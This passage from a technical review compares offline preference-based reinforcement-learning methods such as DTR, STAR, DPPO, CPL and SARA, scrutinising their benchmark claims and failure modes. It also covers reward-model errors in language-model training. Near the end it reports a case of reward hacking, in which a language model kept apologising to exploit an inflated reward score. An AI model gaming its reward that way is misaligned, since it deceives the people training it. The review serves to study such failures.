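DTR's scores are averages over five random seeds, each tested for ten episodes at the end of training. DTR leads Pb-QT, its strongest competitor on locomotion, by 5.8%, though the paper emphasises its 7.1% lead over FTB. The paper also gives a lead of 11.0% for DTR's best checkpoints, but their average of 85.10 is 9.9% above FTB. Picking the best checkpoint also requires the true return.

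Nearly 60% of DTR's lead over FTB comes from the hopper-medium dataset, where DTR scored 90.7 and FTB scored 61.9. That gap is weak evidence about reward errors, because ATAC scored 94.0 on the same dataset with a reward of zero at every step, though with the falls removed.

The scores for FTB, Pb-IQL and Pb-TD3BC on locomotion come from other papers, so they may reflect different training or evaluation. *Uni-RLHF* warns that differences in experimental setup and number of annotators can greatly change final performance. Pb-QT is the fairer comparison because Tu and colleagues ran it themselves. Three datasets account for about three-quarters of DTR's lead over Pb-QT, and on all three Pb-QT's scores varied widely between seeds. Even so, if the seeds are independent, the average lead of 4.6 points is more than four times its standard error, so random variation between seeds is unlikely to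 explain it.

Tuning might explain some of it. Tu and colleagues set $\eta_{max}$ separately for different tasks and datasets, partly using training curves that show the true score. For example, it is 1 for two of the halfcheetah datasets and 0.1 for the third. Someone with only preference labels could not tune it this way.

### What the ablations show

Replacing the growing weight with a constant one lowered the locomotion average by 3.9%, to 79.63. Removing the normalisation lowered it by 3.1%, to 80.30. With both changes, the average was 78.32, and the score on each dataset matched Pb-QT's.

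Pb-QT already contains DTR's central idea of combining whole-trajectory imitation with Q-values, so DTR's whole advantage over Pb-QT comes from the schedule and the normalisation. The useful comparisons for testing the central idea are between Pb-QT and methods that lack either the imitation or the Q-values.

Pb-DT, which does not use Q-values, scored 5.8 points lower than Pb-IQL and 10.8 lower than Pb-QT on the locomotion tasks. Pb-DT stitches least, so it should have done well if bad stitching were the main problem there. Learning from Q-values apparently helped more than it harmed on these tasks. The Adroit results fit the argument for imitation better. Pb-DT scored slightly higher than Pb-QT there, and it had the best scores on both pen datasets, 115.3 and 104.6, compared with 114.0 and 86.6 for DTR.

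DTR's Adroit lead comes from the door and hammer tasks. On the door-opening demonstrations, it scored 33.3 with $\eta_{max}$ set to only 0.005, while Pb-DT scored 14.2. With a weight that small, the Q-values can hardly have influenced the policy during training. The improvement more likely came from the normalised rewards or from choosing among five actions by Q-value. The ablations cover only locomotion, so they don't show which one was responsible.

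Tu and colleagues also trained the locomotion policies on the true reward. With the growing weight alone, the results were close to those of the unmodified method, but adding normalisation lowered them significantly. They suggest that normalising exact rewards makes value estimates inaccurate. Normalising also shifts every reward by a constant, which might change the incentive to stay upright for the hopper and the walker, whose episodes end when they fall.

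For the same reason, normalisation could raise scores without making the learned reward more accurate. When Tu and colleagues added their normalisation to other methods, Pb-IQL's score rose only from 73.29 to 74.24, but Pb-TD3BC's rose from 51.86 to 64.08.

### A later test with a different reward model

In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran DTR on the same locomotion labels and got an average of 81.49, close to the original result. They then replaced its reward with one from C-DPR, a version of their diffusion model that learns to tell steps in preferred segments from steps in rejected ones. With this reward, DTR averaged 82.52.

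The new reward made a much larger difference to plain TD3+BC, which restrains the policy one step at a time. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, TD3+BC averaged 45.87 with the standard reward model and 81.12 with C-DPR. This reduced DTR's advantage over it from about 36 points to 1.4.

This result weakens one of Tu and colleagues' arguments. They cite the low score of Pb-TD3BC as evidence that restraining single steps can't work well with learned rewards. But *Uni-RLHF* also recorded an average of 71.76 for TD3+BC with a transformer reward, and the diffusion reward raised it to the level of DTR. (Pang and colleagues could not reproduce the figure of 71.76. Their own run with a transformer reward averaged 51.77.)

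DTR's shrinking advantage could still mean that it works as intended, because a method that compensates for reward errors should help less when the reward has fewer of them. However, the diffusion reward is also positive at every step by construction, so staying upright always earns the robot more reward. About 90% of TD3+BC's improvement came from the hopper and walker datasets, where falls end the episode. Rerunning TD3+BC with the standard rewards made positive would show how much of the improvement depends on the reward's sign.

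Pang and colleagues also trained IQL policies on very few labels. With the C-DPR reward, the average score was 81.28 for 50 labelled pairs, 79.27 for 2,000, and 65.04 for only two. These locomotion tasks evidently need little information from annotators, so scores on them are limited evidence about correcting reward errors.

Results differed on the Adroit hand, where TD3+BC scored about zero with either reward, far below the sequence models in Tu and colleagues' experiments. IQL with the standard reward averaged 20.09 in Pang and colleagues' runs and 38.10 in Tu and colleagues'. This 18-point difference for the same baseline is larger than DTR's 11-point lead over it, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods on this benchmark.

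### A theorem about a different algorithm

Tu and colleagues accompany DTR with a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best one. The bound has two terms. One comes from errors in the reward and shrinks as the number of labels grows. The other comes from errors in the values:

$$\frac{2c\,r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\,\xi}{N_pH_pC_p + N_oH_oC_o}}.$$

The preference dataset has $N_p$ trajectories of length $H_p$, and the offline dataset has $N_o$ trajectories of length $H_o$. $C_p$ and $C_o$ measure how well the two datasets cover the best policy. The task has $d$ features, $r_{max}$ is the largest possible return, $c$ is a constant and $\xi$ is a logarithmic factor.

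The theorem concerns an algorithm that, like FREEHAND, values each policy by the least favourable reward that fits the labels. DTR doesn't do this because, according to the appendix, the set of plausible rewards is hard to construct for neural networks. Neither the sequence model nor the growing weight appears in the proof.

The theorem does not favour recorded trajectories over stitched ones either. It requires the policy to be a "measurable function" of the preference data, and any algorithm that computes its policy from the data meets this condition, including one that stitches freely. Tu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the condition as a reason to stay with recorded trajectories. The coverage measures $C_p$ and $C_o$ count state-action pairs, so a stitched path made of common steps is well covered. The bound is also too loose to predict performance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a million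 recorded steps, its second term is about ten times the largest possible return, ignoring constants.

To support the theorem, the team trained DTR on the preference segments alone. The average score fell from 82.9 to 73.4, and about half of the drop came from hopper-medium-replay, where the score fell from 92.5 to 49.0. This shows that the unlabelled recordings are useful, but not that following them whole is safer than stitching parts of them together, because DTR could also use the additional recordings for stitching.

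### Nobody measured the stitching

None of DTR's experiments measures stitching errors directly. Tu and colleagues didn't count how often their policies switched between recordings or check whether the Q-values at those points were too high. The closest evidence is a plot of rewards for the first 100 steps of the halfcheetah recording with the lowest true return. There, normalising the average of the reward models' predictions exaggerated the errors, especially the overestimates, while normalising each model's predictions before averaging reduced them. Smaller reward errors should make bad stitches less likely, but the plot covers only a short part of one recording and doesn't show how the policy behaved.

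Researchers could test this directly by finding junctions where the continuation with the highest learned reward comes from another recording but is worse under the true reward, then comparing how often DTR, Pb-QT and Pb-IQL choose it. This requires the true reward, which the locomotion benchmark provides.

### Limiting reward gaps and values in STAR

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, propose two restraints that don't involve whole trajectories. The first acts on the reward model. The usual loss keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a rejected segment widens, so the model can become far too confident about a few labels. STAR replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. The loss for a pair is then lowest at a finite gap in summed reward:

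$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 2.2.

The change can remove the cause of the error in the four-path example. The learned reward there fits the labels better than the true one only because it widens the gap between A and D from 1 to 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the wider gap still has the lower loss, 0.35 compared with 0.41. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.13, the true reward fits better. But a large $\varepsilon$ also narrows gaps that should be wide, such as the true gap of 4 between C and B. Bai and colleagues also found that too large an $\varepsilon$ did harm, and that tasks with fewer labels needed more smoothing.

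The second restraint keeps the policy close to actions with high conservative values. STAR estimates these values with a second Q-function, whose targets use a soft maximum over recorded actions only:

$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\right].$$

A large $\beta$ brings the soft maximum close to the average value, and a small one brings it close to the highest. Of the three recordings that pass through $s_4$, one continues to a learned reward of 4 and two to a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the soft maximum is 2.94, so the move from $s_1$ to $s_4$ is worth 3.94, just below the 4 of trajectory A. With $\beta = 0.5$, the move is worth 4.45, so the bad stitch is valued above trajectory A. STAR's conservative values are provably no higher than the optimal values under the reward it has learned, but they can still be too high if that reward is inflated on a recorded step.

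Bai and colleagues compared STAR with DTR on human labels collected by Kim and colleagues:

| Tasks | DTR | STAR | IQL with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ant mazes | 55.85 | 58.67 | 58.79 |
| Four locomotion datasets | 88.66 | 91.52 | 84.37 |
| Four robot-arm datasets | 74.26 | 77.0 | 78.56 |

STAR's abstract reports a 29.7% improvement over earlier offline methods, but STAR leads DTR by 3% to 5%. On the mazes, STAR's standard deviations range from 10 to 17 points, so the difference there could easily be due to chance. Inverse preference learning, which has no separate reward model, did better than both on the robot arm, with a score of 79.3.

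Unlike Tu and colleagues, the STAR team measured how much values were overestimated. On a running task, they compared the average value estimate for 10,000 states with the true return of the current policy. Two earlier methods overestimated by 32% and 25%, and STAR by 7%. However, the agents in this test learned online from scripted labels, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of inflated rewards from that of errors in value learning. The percentages may also depend on the scale of the learned reward, which preference labels don't fully determine. Removing either restraint lowered performance on three tasks, but these ablations were also online.

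### Recorded trajectories with misjudged returns

Imitating recorded trajectories helps a policy avoid state-action combinations missing from the dataset, but it doesn't correct errors in the learned returns of those trajectories. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a high return imitates the trajectories with the highest learned returns, even if others are actually better.

Random errors in the rewards do limited damage here because they partly cancel over a long trajectory. Suppose 300 of a trajectory's 1,000 steps have independent reward errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The error in the return is typically about 10. This may be one reason the Decision Transformer performs well on corrupted data. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) added random noise to 30% of the recorded steps in three locomotion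 datasets. Many TD methods lost much of their performance, while the Decision Transformer still performed well, especially when the noise affected the states or only a tenth of the trajectories remained.

The highest learned return among many recorded trajectories is likely to be an overestimate, so searching for it brings back some of the risk that staying close to the recorded data reduces. DTR bases all five of its targets on the highest learned return in the dataset.

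Systematic errors in the reward add up over a trajectory. If annotators' bias toward speed adds 0.1 to the reward at each step of a fast run, it adds 100 to the return over 1,000 steps.

Suppose this gives a fast run a higher learned return than a careful run from the same state, although the careful run's true return is higher. DTR's safeguards then all favour the fast run. Conditioning the policy on a high return steers it towards that run, and so do the Q-values. The three reward models rank the runs the same way because they learned from the same annotators, and normalisation preserves that order if the runs have the same length. STAR's smoothing may narrow the gap between the learned returns, but it doesn't reverse their order.

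Tu and colleagues suggest two explanations for DTR's relatively low scores on the halfcheetah and pen tasks. The first is a mismatch of this kind. Annotators may have wanted behaviour that the benchmark's reward doesn't favour, so a policy could follow their preferences well and still score badly. The second is that transformers are poor at stitching, in which case keeping the policy close to recorded trajectories, which is meant to protect it, would also limit its performance. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Scoring the policies with both the benchmark's reward and new human comparisons would help, because a policy that annotators prefer despite its low score would support the first explanation.

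## Methods that do without a fitted step-by-step reward

DTR and STAR constrain a policy that still learns from a fitted reward. Other methods drop the separate reward network, so the policy learner has no fitted step rewards to exploit. These methods still have to infer which action to choose at every state from a preference between two segments, and that inference can also introduce errors.

### Scoring a policy against the preferences

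Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) compares the policy's own actions with those in the two segments. The distance between a policy and a segment of $T$ steps is

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\|a - a_t\|.$$

For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected one $\sigma^-$, training raises the score

$$-\ln\left(1 + e^{\,d(\pi,\sigma^+) - \lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}\right).$$

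This moves the policy towards the actions in the preferred segment and away from those in the rejected one. If $\lambda$ were 1, only the difference between the distances would matter, and the policy could drift far from both segments. A smaller $\lambda$ prevents this drift by giving more weight to staying near the preferred segment.

To use the unlabelled recordings, DPPO first trains a network to predict which of two segments an annotator would prefer, then applies it to random pairs of segments from the offline dataset. A penalty keeps the predictions close to 50/50 when the two segments overlap almost completely. Without it, the predictions could change sharply between nearly identical segments.

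In the four-path example, DPPO correctly moves from $s_1$ to $s_3$, because A won two of its three comparisons and B lost both of its. DPPO can still join parts of different recordings, since its policy depends only on the current state. If A were missing, the policy would follow B to $s_4$ and then C to $s_5$. But DPPO never passes the value of a good ending back to earlier choices, so it can't credit a poor-looking opening for leading to a useful state.

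*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* tests its method, DPPO, with between 100 and 500 human-labelled pairs. On six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for IQL with a Preference Transformer reward and 82.7 for IQL with the true reward. On two datasets in which a robot arm performs several kitchen tasks in a row, DPPO averaged 51.0, compared with 44.1 for IQL with the Preference Transformer reward and 54.7 with the true reward. The researchers acknowledge that DPPO does not model label noise.

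Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, in which annotators judge how far each decision falls short of the best one. They add a bonus for randomness to the return, with weight $\alpha$. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a|s),$$

where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage, or negative regret, of an action. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) can therefore put the policy's log-probabilities where the standard method puts rewards:

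$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)} \ln \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t|s_t).$$

CPL needs no value function or bootstrapping. It also avoids the undetermined constant that can give an agent a false reason to prolong or end an episode, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Given unlimited labels from annotators who judge by regret, CPL recovers the best policy. On simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, it matched earlier methods that use reinforcement learning, while training 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it outperformed them on five of six tasks.

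CPL can still learn the bad stitch. With $\alpha = 1$, no discounting and the four labels from the example, a policy that moves from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and from $s_4$ to $s_5$ with 99% probability each has a total loss of 0.70. If it instead moves to $s_3$ only 1% of the time and to $s_5$ 99.99% of the time, the loss falls to 0.03, and the robot almost always takes the stitched path. This happens because C's moves are already nearly certain, so CPL can fit the label ranking C above A only by making A's opening move unlikely.

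Annotators who judged by regret would split evenly between A and C, because each makes the best choices available from its own starting point. This would push the policy back towards $s_3$. CPL's protection in this example therefore depends on annotators judging by regret, but the labels here follow the return.

Hejna and colleagues also point out that, with finite data, a policy can fit the labels perfectly while giving high probability to actions that are not in the dataset. The method therefore needs a way to discourage such actions. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version whose objective penalises departures from a reference policy.

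### A value function that implies its own reward

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh published in 2023, learns $Q$ directly from the labels. It turns the TD target around, so that any value function implies a reward for each step:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts $Q$ until they predict the labels. This avoids training a separate reward network, but $Q$ still implies a reward for each step. In the four-path example, without discounting, values of 5 for moving from $s_1$ to $s_4$ and 4 for moving on to $s_5$ imply rewards of 1 and 4, the ones that fit the labels better than the true rewards. If $Q$ is fitted to the labels alone, IPL makes the same error as the standard method, and it stitches paths together through the same term, $V(s')$.

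### Imitating what annotators prefer

Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO) stays closer to imitation. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, train an encoder that compresses each trajectory into a vector $z$, and a transformer policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ that reproduces the trajectory from its vector. They then search for a vector $z^*$ that lies nearer to preferred trajectories than to rejected ones, by minimising

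$$\max\left(\|z^* - z^+\| - \|z^* - z^-\| + m,\; 0\right),$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the vectors of the two trajectories and $m$ is a margin. The same loss adjusts the encoder. To act, the policy receives $z^*$ in place of the target return that a Decision Transformer would receive.

Each training vector describes a single recording, so OPPO has no explicit mechanism for stitching. It can still produce new combinations, because $z^*$ doesn't have to match the vector of any recording. In the four-path example, $z^*$ should end up closest to C, which never lost a comparison. But C starts at $s_2$, so the training doesn't determine what the robot does when it starts at $s_1$ with that vector.

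To answer the objection that a policy trained by imitation can't do better than its recordings, Kang and colleagues compared two vectors on nine locomotion datasets. The policy scored a total of 717.7 with $z^*$ and 581.9 with the vector of the recording that had the highest return, and $z^*$ did better on eight of the nine datasets. The search evidently finds a more useful vector than that of the best recording. But this doesn't show that OPPO outperforms the best behaviour in the data, because the lower score comes from the policy's attempts to reproduce the best recording, which often failed, and not from the recording's own return.

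OPPO's main hopper results also used 50,000 scripted comparisons, far more than most work in this field. With 500, its total score over the three hopper datasets fell from 283.1 to 250.9. But with human labels, it averaged 95.6 on four locomotion datasets, compared with 83.7 for IQL with a Preference Transformer reward.

Flow to Better, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates new trajectories to imitate. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, to turn rejected trajectories into preferred ones. The loss is essentially

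$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(\tau^+_k, k, \tau^-)\right\|^2.$$

Here $\tau^+_k$ is the preferred trajectory after $k$ rounds of added noise $\varepsilon$, and the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ predicts that noise given the rejected trajectory $\tau^-$. After training, the model can improve a recorded trajectory, then improve the result again, and the policy imitates the final versions. The stitching now happens inside the generator, which can combine parts of different recordings but can also produce a move that the environment doesn't allow, such as a step through a wall.

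### Plus one for the winner, minus one for the loser

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, skip the fitting and write the rewards down. Every step of a chosen trajectory gets +1 and every step of a rejected one gets −1:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{in the chosen trajectory} \\ -1 & \text{in the rejected trajectory.}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary offline algorithm then learns from these labels. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice, these labels fit the preferences as well as possible, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred trajectory's total reward rises further above the rejected one's.

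When trajectories overlap, the same step can receive both labels, and the algorithm in effect learns their mean. In the four-path example, if the annotator prefers C to D, the move from $s_2$ to $s_4$ receives both labels because both paths begin with it.

| Step | Label from C | Label from D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ to $s_4$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| $s_4$ to $s_5$ | +1 | none | +1 |
| $s_4$ to $s_6$ | none | −1 | −1 |

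The mean gives a sensible result for this pair because the paths differ only after $s_4$. Xu and colleagues note that the mean is generally not the best fit when there are several comparisons.

The original four labels also lead to the right choice. A won twice and lost once, so each of its steps gets 1/3 and the path totals 2/3. The stitched path gets −1 for B's opening and +1 for C's ending, a total of 0. TD learning still joins the two recordings, and the stitched path scores below A only because B lost twice. If the annotator had compared B only with something worse, B's opening would get +1 and the stitched path would beat A, because a label of +1 shows only that a segment beat its opponent, however poor that opponent was.

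Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine locomotion datasets with scripted labels for 20-step segments. The method averaged 65.2, compared with 56.2 for a standard reward model, 39.0 for IPL and 85.0 for the true reward. IPL did poorly even though it was the only one that could use all the unlabelled recordings. But IPL led on the robot-arm tasks in Bai and colleagues' comparison, so its ranking varies a great deal between benchmarks.

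The binary labels also worked better than the reward model when Xu and colleagues reused some clips in four comparisons each, so that 80% of the pairs contained a reused clip. They suggest that the wider gap between the binary labels preserves more information. But a wider gap also changes how strongly an algorithm such as IQL favours the better actions, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for each pair, fitting a model to the binary labels adjusts the network in the same direction as fitting a reward to the preference.

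### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

SARA, which pools the preferred segments and learns a summary of them, computes the reward at each step as

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*).$$

Here $z_t$ encodes the trajectory up to step $t$, and $z_p^*$ encodes the entire preferred set. The reward therefore depends on both how the robot reached a state and what it does there. SARA replaces the Bradley–Terry fit but leaves the later steps unchanged, so IQL learns from these rewards and still stitches trajectories together through TD learning.

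The main test in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* covers four locomotion and two kitchen datasets, with 100 or 500 human-labelled pairs each. These are the average scores after the team reversed a share of the labels at random:

| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | The same, dropping suspect labels | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
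| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

DPPO's average falls mostly because of one dataset, hopper-medium-expert, where its score dropped from 108.1 to 28.9 at a 20% error rate and then recovered to 55.1 at 40%. More errors should not raise the score, so part of that drop must be due to chance. The team reports that SARA's lead over each competitor is statistically significant across 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. However, each dataset appears four times with mostly the same labels, so the combinations are not independent and the test overstates how certain the result is.

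With the true reward, IQL averaged 76.2, slightly less than SARA with a fifth of its labels reversed, so these datasets too may not need an accurate reward. The team's measurements on hopper-medium-expert with unaltered labels support this. Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the true rewards, yet its policy scored 89.6, higher than the 80.5 for SARA, whose rewards had a correlation of 0.55.

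An ablation gives better evidence for SARA's central idea. When the team encoded trajectories one by one and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the encodings, the score on hopper-medium-replay with 10% of labels reversed fell from 83.7 to 65.2. However, this simpler version did about as well as SARA on two of the four locomotion datasets.

### Searching a representation learned without rewards

Yang and colleagues presented FB-PbRL at the ICML conference in 2026. Before using any preferences, it learns from the recordings where each action tends to lead. The discounted number of future visits to a pair $(s',a')$, starting from $(s,a)$, is approximately

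$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a').$$

The "forward" network $F$ describes the futures that an action leads to under a policy suited to the task $z$, and the "backward" network $B$ describes the places it might visit. Once both are trained, the value of an action for any task is

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Specifying a task then means finding the vector $z$. FB-PbRL describes each segment by the average of $B$ over its steps and searches for the $z$ that minimises

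$$-\ln\frac{e^{z^\top z_{\sigma^+}}}{e^{z^\top z_{\sigma^+}} + e^{z^\top z_{\sigma^-}}}.$$

It also fine-tunes both networks during the search.

Yang and colleagues' derivation starts from a reward model, although they describe the method as avoiding one. They assume a reward that is linear in the features, $r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top\psi$, and show that searching for $z$ is the Bradley–Terry fit in different coordinates. The method replaces a flexible reward network with a few hundred numbers, which leaves less freedom to overfit. It also trains $F$ and $B$ by bootstrapping, so it can stitch trajectories together through its predictions of future visits.

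To avoid datasets where any reward would produce a good policy, the team used recordings from agents that explored out of curiosity, without a task. Scripts labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments for each of 16 tasks. The table gives average returns, with a maximum of about 1,000. OPRL and LiRE fit a reward and then use IQL.

| Tasks | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
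|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 202 | 251 | 276 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged walker | 242 | 247 | 254 | 232 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 309 | 569 | 631 | 379 | 663 | 847 |
| Four-room maze | 16 | 24 | 337 | 102 | 69 | 571 |

These gains are large, but on the two-legged robots most of them do not come from dropping the reward model. When Yang and colleagues used a standard learned reward in the same fine-tuning, the averages were 537 for the runner, 601 for the walker and 714 for the four-legged robot. That version achieved about 70% of FB-PbRL's lead over the best competitor on the runner and the walker, and 38% on the four-legged robot. The pretrained representation and the different policy learner probably explain much of the rest of the gap to the IQL-based methods. Running IQL with the true reward on these recordings would show how much.

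FB-PbRL tolerates scarce and noisy labels fairly well. Cutting the labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered its score on the four-legged robot by about 10%. With 20% of the labels corrupted, some reversed and others turned into ties, it still outperformed every competitor on that robot. With 200 human-labelled pairs for a button-pressing task, however, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, barely more than the 70.0% for LiRE, which fits a reward. It also failed at the maze's bottom-right goal, an area the recordings rarely cover, scoring 6 against OPRL's 53.

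### Dividing credit without a reward

Methods without a reward network must still decide which actions made a segment better. They do this in very different ways, as the earlier choice between a gamble and a safe action, with four correct labels, shows. The gamble appears three times in preferred segments and twice in rejected ones, so Binary Reward Labeling gives it a mean reward of 0.2. The safe action appears once in a preferred segment and twice in rejected ones, so its mean is −0.33. The learner therefore chooses the gamble, even though it loses 90% of the time.

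DPPO can avoid this mistake. Its predictor labels pairs from the whole offline dataset, where most gambles lose, so the safe action wins most of the new comparisons. This supports the argument in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* that predicting a preference is easier than recovering the rewards behind it. But DPPO then treats every action in a preferred segment as equally worth copying, including any poor ones.

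### The same labels, the same bias

None of these methods can distinguish a taste that annotators share from the true objective. In the earlier example, one segment is better by 1 but slower by 2, and annotators who like speed choose it 35% of the time. After many comparisons, Binary Reward Labeling gives that segment's steps a mean reward of about −0.29. Without the bias, the mean would be +0.46. Reversing a fifth of the unbiased labels at random would lower it only to +0.28, which still has the right sign.

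CPL has the same weakness in a more general form. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns the best policy for some reward, and that more labels improve its implicit estimate of the annotators' reward. If the annotators favor speed, more labels therefore make the policy faster.

One demonstration of SARA shows how easily a consistent feature of the preferred examples enters a policy. In a reaching task for a simulated arm, all the preferred examples moved counter-clockwise. The team never told the encoder about direction, but when they added SARA's reward to the task's own, the arm took the longer counter-clockwise route to a new target. The team wanted this result, but SARA would have learned the direction just as well if it had been an irrelevant habit of the annotators.

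### How far imitation can go

Methods close to imitation depend heavily on the recordings. In the four-room maze, where the recordings came from curious agents wandering without a goal, DPPO and OPPO averaged 16 and 24, while OPRL, which used a fitted reward and IQL, reached 337. OPRL could choose which pairs to label, which may explain part of the gap, but LiRE, which could not choose its pairs, reached 102. On the walker, all four methods scored about the same, so fitting a reward and learning values doesn't always improve on poor recordings.

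On the two datasets for turning a pen, however, DPPO averaged 75.7, compared with 52.6 for IQL with the true reward. DPPO's defenders suggest that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. Some of DPPO's skill may again come from the human demonstrations in the recordings. When *Similarity as Reward Alignment* reran the methods on these datasets, their average scores were mostly similar, and individual scores varied widely between episodes.

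FB-PbRL shows that a method without a separate reward network can perform far better than the aimless recordings it learns from. It does so by learning values for combinations of steps that no recording contains, so if the labels lead it to a vector $z$ that overrates some state, it will also overrate every action that leads there.

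## How the problem differs in language models trained on human feedback

Developers train chatbots and robots on pairwise preferences in much the same way, but errors in the learned reward lead to a different kind of failure in chatbots. Stitching combines parts of different recordings that pass through a shared state. If a chatbot's state includes everything written so far, its answers can't be stitched together, because they never return to a shared state once they differ.

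### Every text has one history

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition just appends that token to the state. Two texts can begin alike, but once they diverge they can't reach the same state again, because the state includes every earlier token.

In the four-path example, B and C both pass through $s_4$, which lets TD learning attach C's inflated ending to B's opening. If each state contained its history, B would pass through "$s_1, s_4$" and C through "$s_2, s_4$". These states would have separate values, and no recording would continue from "$s_1, s_4$" to $s_5$. In text generation, each state does contain its history, so the last state and action together contain the entire answer. A policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs can therefore write only answers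 that were recorded in full.

For the same reason, per-step coverage loses its advantage over trajectory coverage. Suppose each recorded text has two tokens, each chosen as A or B by coin toss, and the target policy always outputs AA.

| | Probability under the target policy | Probability in the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token is A | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Second token is A, after A | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
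| Whole text is AA | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

State-action and trajectory concentrability are both 4. For 20 tokens, both are about a million. In the earlier row of 20 rooms, where the state did not include past doors, state-action concentrability was only 2. Jia and colleagues proved that per-step coverage can be enough, but they acknowledge that the two measures are essentially the same when a language model appends tokens to its context.

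The reward model also usually gives the complete answer a single score instead of dividing credit among the steps, so it has no step rewards whose errors could cancel in one text and reappear in another.

### Where stitching comes back

Reward models are neural networks, which tend to treat similar inputs similarly, so a mistake about one text can carry over to another that shares no state with it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a case from 2026 in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising because this raised its reward, and training collapsed. Apologies probably improved some of the rated answers, but the reward model also gave higher scores to answers they did not improve. This resembles a bad stitch, except that the overestimated element is a phrase rather than a step.

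Exact stitching can become possible again when a language model acts in an environment. Suppose a coding agent can reach the same file state in several ways. If its value network takes only the files as input, runs that reach that state share a value estimate, and TD learning can join them. This doesn't work if the input is the whole transcript, because each state then has only one history. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about robotics, where states recur and the per-step bounds can be much tighter than trajectory bounds.

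### New answers, old labels

*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) describes the usual training method in three steps. The language model first learns to imitate answers written by people. Labellers then compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can collect fresh labels and repeat the last two steps, but the labels are fixed within each round.

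A language model can always try a new answer because the outcome of appending a token is certain, whereas an offline robot can't try a new path because nobody knows where it would lead. The language model lacks only a human judgement of the new answer. The main danger is therefore that the reward model gives too high a score to an answer unlike any that people rated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the rated pairs and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are too high. The same selection effect favours overestimated paths in stitching, but here it applies to whole answers.

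To limit the effect, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, normally the model from the imitation step. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely writes. The best policy for this objective is

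$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

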